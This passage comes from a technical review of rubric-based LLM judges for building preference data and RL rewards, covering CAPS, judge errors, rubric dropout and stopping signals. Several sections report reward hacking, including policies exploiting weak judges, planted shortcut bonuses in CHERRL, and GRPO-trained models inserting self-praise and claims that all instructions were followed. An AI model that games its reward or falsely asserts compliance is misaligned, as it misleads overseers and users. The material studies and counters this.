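Scoring edited copies would test cause better. A developer could replace the diagnosis in C with neutral text of the same length and ask the blind judge again. A length limit would take less work. The maximum ratio of 1.5 in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and the limit of 100 tokens in *Olmo 3* would each exclude C and D, but CAPS has neither limit.

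### What training on the pairs achieved

Wang and colleagues built three datasets. The general dataset has 20,000 pairs, based on criteria that a model extracted from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The medical one has about 2,000, based on an existing set of medical rubrics. The legal one has 6,158, based on 2,019 provisions of Chinese law. The table compares Qwen3-8B before training, after DPO on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, and after DPO on the CAPS pairs for each field. IFEval and IFBench, scored strictly here, test how well a model follows explicit instructions. PLawBench and MSLR test legal reasoning.

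| Benchmark | CAPS pairs | Before training | Human-labelled pairs | CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 20,000 | 82.26 | 84.47 | 86.32 |
| IFBench | 20,000 | 25.67 | 32.33 | 35.00 |
| AlpacaEval | 20,000 | 57.00 | 66.51 | 68.59 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 20,000 | 59.00 | 58.96 | 74.53 |
| HealthBench | about 2,000 | 41.53 | 45.19 | 45.30 |
| PLawBench | 6,158 | 41.29 | 44.94 | 47.89 |
| MSLR | 6,158 | 55.58 | 45.03 | 61.62 |

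The general pairs did better than the human-labelled ones on all four general benchmarks, and the same was true for Qwen3-14B. The largest gain was in creative writing. On the two legal benchmarks, CAPS improved the 8B model by 6.6 and 6.0 points and the 14B model by 4.9 and 5.4. The human-labelled pairs made both models much worse on MSLR, but they weren't chosen for legal work. In medicine the two datasets performed about equally well, even though CAPS used few medical pairs. However, other reasonable cut-offs for the rubric scores would have put CAPS slightly behind.

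Most of the other differences are modest too, and Wang and colleagues trained each model only once. The IFBench scores are all multiples of a third of a point, which fits a test of 300 prompts. On a test of that size, the lead of 2.67 points over the human-labelled pairs amounts to eight prompts, and the sampling error on a score of 35% is about 2.8 points.

The 20,000 CAPS pairs also had advantages besides how they were selected, including new prompts and responses from newer models. A more controlled experiment limited CAPS to 5,000 of the criteria. With 10,000 pairs each, CAPS scored 32.00 on IFBench and the human-labelled data scored 31.33, a difference of two prompts. 3,000 CAPS pairs scored 30.33, the same as 5,000 human-labelled pairs. These results support a moderate gain in efficiency, but not the larger advantage that the main comparison suggests.

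Another possible explanation for the gains is distillation, in which the policy learns by imitating stronger models. To test this, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B directly on answers from each of two such models. Its IFBench score fell from 25.67 to 24.33 with one and to 23.33 with the other, so plain imitation doesn't account for the gains. But this control used supervised fine-tuning on the original HelpSteer3 prompts. It therefore doesn't show how much DPO benefits from having a stronger model's answers in the pairs.

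### Which parts of the method mattered

The comparisons in the next table are more useful because they all draw on the same kind of response pool. The last four rows add the parts of CAPS one at a time.

| Pairs used to train Qwen3-8B | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.67 | 41.29 |
| Random pairs from the pool | 29.67 | 33.39 |
| Chosen by the blind judge alone | 31.67 | 42.49 |
| Chosen by the rubric judge alone | 31.00 | 44.10 |
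| CAPS without either filter | 28.67 | 46.21 |
| With the activation test | 31.33 | 46.65 |
| With the attribution ratio as a filter too | 33.00 | 46.95 |
| Full method, with ranking | 35.00 | 47.89 |

On IFBench, the filters and ranking account for about two-thirds of the total gain. Without them, CAPS did no better than random pairs. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall from 35.00 to 28.67 to removing the activation test, but that version also lacks the attribution ratio. The test alone accounts for the rise from 28.67 to 31.33.

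The legal results are different. CAPS without its filters provided about three-quarters of the PLawBench gain, so most of the benefit there came from the prompts and from grouping responses by whether they applied the right provision. Random pairs lowered the score by almost 8 points. Two fluent legal answers can rely on different rules, and a random label often favors the wrong one. None of the benchmarks tests explanations as such, but explanations of mistakes are probably more like the legal case, since a fluent explanation can easily give the wrong reason. If so, a precise criterion and suitable prompts may matter more than the formulas.

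DeepSeek-V3.2 served as both judges and also wrote the prompts. Separate instructions hide the criterion from the blind judge but don't remove shared biases, such as a preference for length. Wang and colleagues tried three other models as blind judges on 50 pairs. The resulting ratios had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.84 with the originals, and the top 30% of pairs stayed the same. This suggests that the choice of blind judge has little effect, but different models can share a bias, and 50 pairs is a small sample.

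The procedure also discards most of the responses it generates. The medical data used 22,408 criteria, with two prompts per criterion and 20 responses per prompt, for a total of 896,320 responses. Two judges scored each response three times, which took 5.38 million calls, or about 2,700 for each pair kept. Wang and colleagues put the total cost at $1,600 to $1,900, which is less than a dollar per pair.

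## When the judge credits criteria that the explanation does not meet

Picking the highest-scoring explanation from a pool also tends to pick out the judge's mistakes. Suppose eight explanations each fail one criterion, and the judge wrongly credits a failed criterion 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of them gets full marks is

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$$

and that explanation becomes the chosen text. The chance is 19% with two candidates and 97% with 32, the number that Yu and colleagues sampled.

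A flawed explanation can still be selected when the pool contains a good one. If seven of the eight explanations fail a criterion and the eighth meets them all, there is a 52% chance that at least one flawed explanation ties for the top score. Breaking ties at random would select a flawed one 29% of the time.

These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent, but explanations from one policy often share a flaw, and a judge that overlooks it once may overlook it every time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic reward checks. In one study of answer checkers, errors on eight responses to the same prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Correlated errors affect fewer prompts but are harder to remove. Scoring each explanation twice and requiring credit both times would cut the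 57% to about 8% if errors were independent, but would not reduce it at all if the judge repeated its mistakes.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a more general version of the argument. If a share $h^2$ of the variance in scores reflects real differences, the top candidate's true lead over the mean averages $h^2$ times its measured lead. With eight candidates and roughly normal scores, the top one scores about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on average. If half the variance is noise, its true lead is only about 0.7 standard deviations. A larger pool still helps because the true lead grows too, but its top score overstates quality by more.

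Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested how well a judge picks the best response. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its picks with stored reference scores. The picks achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. Across the whole dataset, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, largely because some prompts had better responses than others. Among responses to the same prompt, which is what matters for preference pairs, the correlation was 0.27. Two-thirds of the comparisons were ties, which a developer would drop. When neither set of scores was tied, the two sets agreed on the better response only 68% of the time.

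Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly worked much better than asking it to score them separately. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% for separate scoring, although 500 of those pairs were very easy. When scoring separately, GPT-5 gave each response a single score, so a judge with a good rubric might do better.

### Random mistakes and mistakes with a pattern

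The harm from a wrong label depends on what caused it. Every pair has the same weight at the start of DPO, so if a random 10% of the labels are wrong, they cancel out another 10% that are correct, leaving 80% of the training signal in the right direction. Mistakes with a pattern don't cancel out, so if the judge credits any explanation that opens with "Your mistake was", the policy learns to use that opening.

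Gupta and Joshi conclude that the same distinction matters more in online training than how often the judge errs. Random errors multiply the learning signal by $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the share of failures that the judge wrongly credits and $\rho^-$ is the share of successes that it wrongly rejects. This mostly slows learning, though it can also lower final accuracy when training time is limited. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped.

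Errors that the policy can trigger are far more harmful than errors it cannot trigger. When researchers made an arithmetic checker accept wrong answers containing the word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. But the policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when a policy can adapt to a judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same responses under the same rubrics, so any difference between the training judge's score and the panel's comes from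 how they apply the criteria.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical marks and 75.8% of science marks, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of all its medical marks and 19.8% of all its science marks. Judging by the panel's scores for the untrained policy, it therefore credited roughly 14% of unmet criteria in medicine and 28% in science, compared with about 6% and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. Even a 7% error rate would give the pool of eight flawed explanations a 44% chance of containing at least one that received full marks.

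To follow the problem during training, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. It is the share of newly earned credit, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in R_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c}$$

- $A_t$ is the set of criteria, across all prompts, that the training judge credits at checkpoint $t$ but did not credit at the previous checkpoint, 25 iterations earlier.
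- $R_t$ is the part of $A_t$ that all three panel members reject.
- $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$.

Suppose the judge newly credits the policy's answer to the fractions question with naming the error (weight 3), explaining why adding the denominators fails (weight 3) and offering a check (weight 1). If the whole panel rejects only the second credit, the rate is 3/7, or 43%. The measure is conservative because a credit counts as wrong only if every panel member rejects it.

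Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training score kept rising, but the panel's score for the medical policy rose only from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Under the strong judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Using a larger policy didn't prevent the increase under the weak medical judge. The exploitation rates for the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

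Part of the rise could happen without gaming. Once the policy has learned to meet the easier criteria, real improvements become rarer, so random wrong credits make up a larger share of the new credit. But random errors don't easily explain why the panel's score stopped rising. At GPT-4o-mini's error rates, they would leave a little under 60% of the learning signal, which should have been enough for progress to continue more slowly.

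HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, provides an outside check. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, but it is 19% by their figures. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Both policies finished with higher HealthBench scores than they started with, although blind judges preferred the untrained model's answers overall.

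The panel also makes mistakes. Measured against about 3,200 marks per field from human experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on met and unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Training with these two judges had very different results, even though their scores were only four to six points apart. Each configuration had only one training run, so some of the difference in results could be chance, but the pattern was similar in both fields.

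### What the judges credited by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each one, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples below illustrate each kind of mistake with the fractions question.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Explanation wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names the student's error and says why it gives a wrong answer | "You added the tops and the bottoms. The answer is 5/6." |
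| Infers content that isn't there | 34.6% | Says why adding the bottoms fails | "Rewrite both fractions as sixths before you add them." |
| Matches the topic too loosely | 29.4% | Says that halves and thirds are different sizes | "The bottom number of a fraction tells you something important." |

The first explanation names the error but gives no reason. The second tells the student what to do without saying why, and the third is on topic but never makes the required claim.

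Crediting inferred content is an especially serious problem for explanations, because a judge that understands fractions can fill in a missing step that the student can't. A preference pair built on that mistake trains the policy to treat the step as optional. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar failure, called vacuous credit, in which judges give high marks even though the required information is absent.

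The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both and stayed stable throughout training. So the policy seems to have triggered the same kinds of mistake more often, rather than new kinds.

Newer judges still credit unmet criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-5.4 marked a requirement to combine similar software tests as met because some tests complied, although others didn't. Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake, rejecting an answer that described a safeguard because the answer didn't explicitly call it necessary. Telling a judge to be stricter could therefore replace wrong credits with wrong rejections.

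### Better judges and clearer criteria

The most direct remedy is a stronger judge, and the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues is good evidence for it. Cost is less of an obstacle with fixed pairs than in online training, because the judge only has to score a fixed set of texts before training.

Using several judges is less reliable than it sounds, because they often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided only about as much independent information as two. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging the Judges* that training on a plain average of several judges' scores worked no better than training on the best single judge's scores. They got better results by giving confident judges more weight and excluding responses on which the judges disagreed strongly. They tested this with GRPO, but a developer could also drop preference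 pairs on which judges disagree.

Rewriting the criteria can help with some of these mistakes. Roy and colleagues collect examples in which the judge wrongly credited a criterion, then have a model propose new wording. The model can split a compound criterion, replace an abstract requirement with something observable, or state what doesn't deserve credit. For example, "names the student's error and says why it gives a wrong answer" would become two criteria, and the second could add that stating a rule about common denominators is not enough. They keep a change only if the judge's reliability stays above a set level, which guards against making the criteria too strict.

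### A stopping signal

Under the weak judge, the training score did not show that the policy had stopped improving. The exploitation rate would have shown it, but computing that rate requires three frontier models to mark every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes less computation, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities.

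At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The same policy then measures how likely each response is with the rubric and without it:

$$\Delta(t) = \frac{1}{nK} \sum_{i,j} \big[\, \ell_{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j}) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(o_{i,j}) \,\big]$$

- $o_{i,j}$ is response $j$ to prompt $i$, written with the rubric.
- $\ell_{\text{rubric}}$ is its average log-probability per token with the rubric in the instructions.
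- $\ell_{\text{prompt}}$ is the same average when the policy sees only the prompt.
- $n$ is the number of prompts (300), and $K$ is the number of responses per prompt (10).

If the averages are −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.4. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it.

The gap correlated closely with the panel's score in all four runs (0.91 to 0.97) and always peaked within 100 training steps of it. On the medical questions with the weak judge, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, while stopping when the training score peaked lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The benefit was small in these runs because the policies mostly levelled off and did not get much worse.

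In the same test, the panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 in medicine when the policy's instructions included the rubric. After training, the policy's score without the rubric never exceeded 0.38. Including the rubric when generating the chosen texts for preference pairs could therefore produce much higher-scoring texts than sampling without it, though the panel's score does not measure qualities that the rubric omits.

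The calculation doesn't depend on GRPO, so a developer could also use it to choose among DPO checkpoints. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

### Changing the criteria during training

A policy can exploit a judge's mistake more easily if the same criterion earns credit at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a random part of each rubric at every step, always keeping at least three criteria. The judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so the comparison between them stays fair. The reward is still the weighted share of criteria met, but counts only those that remain.

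They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade responses to separate test questions every 20 steps. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8B model when trained with and without dropout of about half the criteria. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Field | Training | Peak score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
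| Medicine | Dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | Full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | Dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline in science but was far from preventing it. The policy trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the late score with dropout. Stopping training at that peak would therefore have helped more than dropout, provided the developer could recognise it.

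The medical evidence is weaker. Yang and colleagues ran every configuration once except dropout with the 4B medical model, which had late scores of 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another. The model trained on the full rubric scored 23.2, so dropout gained three points in the first run and nothing in the second. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, and dropout also improved the late science scores of both smaller models.

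Dropping more criteria isn't always better. In the 8B medical experiments, dropout rates from 20% to 50% gave higher late scores than the full rubric, but a rate of 60% gave a slightly lower one, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little. A rubric may also contain several criteria that reward the same thing. If two such criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together. In their main comparisons, this gave late scores 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but in the earlier pair of 4B medical runs it was 1.1 points worse.

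Developers can't apply dropout to fixed pairs in the same way, because the rubric is used only before training starts. Relabelling pairs at random could also introduce errors. If the fractions rubric kept only its last three criteria, explanation B would score 4 out of 4 and explanation A would score 3, which reverses the preference. A still scores higher under the other nine possible sets of three criteria. A developer could instead test each pair by removing criteria at random many times, and keep the pair only if its label usually stays the same. That would remove labels that depend on a single doubtful mark, but not those where the judge makes the same mistake on several criteria.

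### Finding a shortcut in the training records

Gaming is hard to study when nobody knows exactly which mistakes the judge makes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a known mistake. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each response under the rubric. A second judge checks for a particular feature, which earns the response a bonus of 0.5. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers can see both parts.

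The experiments tested bonuses for specific words, blessings, self-praise and a particular format, each on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. Exploitation began between step 68, for blessings on HealthBench, and step 478, for self-praise on the instruction-following dataset. In the other two runs, the model may have produced the rewarded feature too rarely to learn from the bonus.

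Exploitation tended to start earlier when the feature was about as common in good responses as in poor ones. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, and the policy needed more than 450 steps to exploit it on both datasets. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern also matters for fixed pairs. A bad habit that often appears in otherwise good explanations will also appear in many chosen texts, and a score for overall quality won't reveal it.

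Some shortcuts made the policy much worse. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for such shortcuts in the training records. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is, and narrows down when it began. The best version found the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where exploitation grew slowly. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

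This comparison doesn't measure false alarms, because all six runs contained a shortcut. Each run also had only one deliberate bias, whereas a real judge has many biases. The agent reports the problem but doesn't correct it.

With fixed pairs, a developer could look for the same kinds of shortcut by comparing chosen and rejected texts, since there are no early and late responses to compare. If "Your mistake was" opens 60% of the chosen explanations and 20% of the rejected ones, the developer would then check whether the chosen explanations actually identify the mistake.

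### Judges that run code, and what happens with DPO

Some criteria can be checked without judgement. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* introduces ReVeR, a judge that can write and run short Python programs. In one example, a response had to contain the letter p at least 15 times. ReVeR counted 16 in one response and 13 in the other, and chose the first. Rubric-ARM, a judge that only reads the text, chose the second every time.

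Running code could help with explanations that involve calculations, which is where GPT-4 gave most of its undeserved credit in the 2024 feedback study. A program can confirm that 1/2 + 1/3 is 5/6, or that adding two discounts gives 30%, not 8%. It can't check whether an explanation makes clear why the student's method fails, so the judge still has to assess that.

The same study has the closest comparison between fixed pairs and online training, because it uses both judges with both methods. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MulDimIF and IFEval both test instruction following. The average also includes two other benchmarks. The loose version of IFEval also accepts a response that passes once its first line, last line or formatting marks are removed.

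| Training | Judge | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | MulDimIF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 72.1 | 74.5 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
| DPO | Rubric-ARM | 73.9 | 79.5 | 54.4 | 55.5 |
| DPO | ReVeR | 77.1 | 80.2 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| GRPO | Rubric-ARM | 63.4 | 75.4 | 39.3 | 51.8 |
| GRPO | ReVeR | 76.0 | 79.7 | 58.7 | 56.6 |

With Rubric-ARM, DPO improved the policy, but GRPO made it much worse at following instructions. The GRPO policy had learned to praise its own work. Of its 541 IFEval responses, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, up from 10 before training, and 56 of those included an explicit claim to have followed the instructions, up from 1. It also began 117 responses with a heading or bold line, up from 17.

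The counts don't show that DPO prevents this behaviour. The only DPO policies they cover were trained on ReVeR's pairs, and those policies ended 15 or 16 responses with a summary or self-assessment. There is no count for DPO with Rubric-ARM, the judge that GRPO exploited.

The IFEval scores give some indirect evidence. After GRPO with Rubric-ARM, the loose score is 12.0 points higher than the strict one, which suggests that many failures came from material added around the answer. After DPO with the same judge, the gap is 5.6 points, compared with 2.4 before training and 3.1 after DPO with ReVeR. So DPO may have taught some of the same habits, but much less strongly.

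Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the pairs. DPO training made one pass over about 20,000 pairs, while GRPO generated six new responses to each of about 21,600 prompts, and the two methods used different losses. More passes over the pairs could bring the DPO results closer to those from GRPO. Each combination also had only one training run.

None of these studies measured the exploitation rate under DPO, so it is unknown whether the rate would rise with fixed pairs. A fairly simple experiment could test this by having GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B label the same pool of explanations, training one DPO policy on each set of labels, and having the reference panel mark both policies at regular intervals.

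## When the rubric is met and the explanation gets worse

A judge can mark every criterion correctly and still pick the worse explanation if the rubric omits or underweights whatever makes it worse. Suppose a rubric for the fractions question has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine are presence criteria, which require an explanation to include something, such as the student's error, the correct sum or a real-life example. The tenth is an absence criterion, which requires it to avoid something, in this case false statements.

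One explanation is short and correct, and includes five of the nine items in the rubric. Another is padded and includes eight, but also contains the false claim that a sixth is bigger than a third.

| | Short | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| Presence criteria met, out of nine | 5 | 8 |
| Avoids false statements | met | not met |
| Score | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score multiplied by the correctness mark | 0.6 | 0 |

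All the marks are correct, yet the padded explanation becomes the chosen text. Multiplying each score by correctness, as in the 2024 feedback study, reverses the order. Giving the tenth criterion more than three times the weight of each other criterion would also reverse it, because the padded explanation leads by three presence criteria.

By the same arithmetic, online training can reward a policy for padding. Suppose that adding a sentence to the short explanation has a probability $p$ of meeting another presence criterion and a probability $q$ of introducing a false statement. With equal weights, the expected score changes by $0.1(p - q)$, so the sentence raises it whenever $p > q$. After the first error, further errors don't lower the score. With the multiplier, the expected change is roughly $0.1p - 0.6q$ when both probabilities are small, so $p$ must be more than about six times $q$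 for the sentence to raise the expected score. Neither rule penalizes length itself, which isn't among the ten criteria.

### Why rubrics mostly list what to include

Real rubrics are nearly as lopsided as this one. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest in neither group. The table also shows the weighted share of each kind of criterion that their medical policy met before and after training with the strong judge.

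| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Several items of a given kind | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| All presence criteria | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Avoiding something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
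| Avoiding incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| All absence criteria | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The overall score rose by 13.5 points, with almost all of the gain coming from presence criteria. Scores for disclaimers rose most, perhaps because a policy can add nearly the same disclaimer to any medical answer.

The imbalance arises because a teacher can list in a few minutes what an explanation of 1/2 + 1/3 should contain, but couldn't list every way it might go wrong. The explanation might say that sixths are bigger than thirds, that denominators never matter, or that the student should have multiplied. A general ban on false statements covers all of these, but it is harder to apply than a presence criterion because the judge has to check every sentence against its own knowledge, rather than look for one thing that the criterion describes.

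Instructions for writing rubrics can add to the imbalance. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tell the model that writes their rubrics to consider every element of a perfect response and turn each one into a criterion. They also ask for specific, objective wording, and give "the response must be accurate" as an example of a criterion that is too vague. They warn against rubrics that only list things to mention, but their advice still makes it much easier to add a required fact than a general check for errors.

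The imbalance is smaller in HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics include penalties. There, presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight and absence criteria 22.5%.

### Judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether higher rubric scores meant better answers by comparing the trained medical policy with the model it started from. Three frontier models marked the answers against the rubric and preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged the answers blind, without the rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%.

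The rubric scores and the blind judges disagreed on 312 of the 432 prompts where neither produced a tie. In 304 of those cases, the trained policy scored higher on the rubric but the judges preferred the untrained model.

The blind judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The last column shows the changes when the same policy answered questions from HealthBench, which it was not trained on.

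| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness improved on the training field, and it is the quality closest to what presence criteria measure. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and all three judges gave the trained policy lower overall ratings.

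The fall in correctness seems to come mainly from answers making more claims, rather than from the claims becoming less reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met (−0.01). A student may still come away with more false beliefs, but shorter answers could be enough to fix this.

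These correlations don't prove that presence criteria caused the longer answers, as the study acknowledges. They are calculated across answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, which removes differences in difficulty between prompts. But any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate. A better test would be to train two policies with different balances of presence and absence criteria, keeping everything else the same.

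The rubric also can't fully explain the decline in quality, because the judge's mistakes evidently made it worse. With the same medical rubrics, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one. Across the four runs, ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one in medicine, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science. Mistakes may also account for some of the decline under the strong judge, since the reference panel rejected some of its new credits too.

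### How far to trust the blind judges

Blind judges have their own preferences, and in this experiment the instructions shaped them. The judges were told to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Correctness scores depended on the number of errors, so an answer with one or two would get about 5 and one with three or four would get 3. This penalizes a longer answer even if the same share of its claims is correct. Padding could also lower the ratings for conciseness and relevance.

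These are reasonable standards for medical advice, but they make the preference for shorter answers less surprising. A judge asked only which answer was more useful might have chosen differently. The same models gave both sets of verdicts, so the experiment mainly shows how much a judge's verdict depends on the criteria it is given.

In the comparison with human experts, the experts marked answers only on individual criteria and did not say which of two whole answers was better. The answers also came from older models. It is therefore unknown whether doctors or patients would also prefer the untrained model's answers.

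On HealthBench, the blind judges preferred the untrained model by majority vote on 57% of the prompts where neither method tied, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller effect is consistent with HealthBench's better balance of criteria. That balance could affect the rubric scores, but it can't explain the smaller drop in the blind ratings, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the blind judges never saw them. It seems more likely that the ratings fell less because the answers grew less on HealthBench (1.7 times).

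The finding that the answers got worse is still credible. Conciseness fell by almost 3 points on a 7-point scale, and the growth in length can be measured objectively. It is much less certain how much worse the answers became overall.

A developer with fixed pairs can make the same comparison before training by having a blind judge choose between the texts in each pair. If the judge often picks the rejected text, the rubric probably omits something that affects the judge's choice. CAPS already drops such pairs, because it requires the chosen text to have the higher blind score. This also removes pairs where the rubric is right and the judge is wrong, so it is worth reading some of the disagreements before dropping them.

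### Adding criteria against known tricks

When a developer sees a policy exploit the rubric, the most direct fix is to add a criterion against that behavior. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. Early in their experiments, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric. One ruled out oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other required a complete response that didn't break off in its last sentence.

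They report that this fully solved the problem, and that the self-praise and overlong responses came back when they removed the criteria. But they support this with examples rather than counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. They had also trained a better judge, raising its agreement with human experts from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728, and found it harder to mislead. The final model's score on their benchmark rose from 51.4 to 58.1, but that gain reflects the whole method. Criteria like these also cover only tricks that someone has already noticed, and neither of them would catch the false statement about sixths.

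He and colleagues also compared ways of combining the marks into a reward. When a response earned 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise, so that successes could not make up for a failure, the trained policy scored 58.1 on the benchmark. It scored 53.6 when the reward was the share of criteria met. They report 55.7 for an even mixture of the two, but the three category scores behind that figure average 52.8, so the mixture apparently did worst. The benchmark counts only responses that meet every criterion, which favors training on the same rule.

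All-or-nothing scoring is less suitable for labelling explanations. The short explanation and the padded one each fail at least one criterion, so both would score 0 and could not form a preference pair. This scoring works best when every criterion is a requirement, as with explicit instructions, but most of the nine presence criteria for the fractions question are optional.

### Adding criteria during training

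*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks for missing criteria while the policy trains. For each prompt, it compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version, either the initial model or the policy from the previous step. Another model, o3-mini, lists the differences the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. Once duplicates are removed, this adds about eight criteria to a human-written rubric.

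They give a mathematical reason for wanting a complete rubric. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and some are missing, the error in the policy's update has an upper limit:

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert^2}\;\sum_{i \in M} |w_i|$$

- $g_{\text{true}}$ is the average update with every relevant criterion included.
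- $g_{\text{rubric}}$ is the average update with the incomplete rubric.
- $M$ is the set of missing criteria, and $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$.
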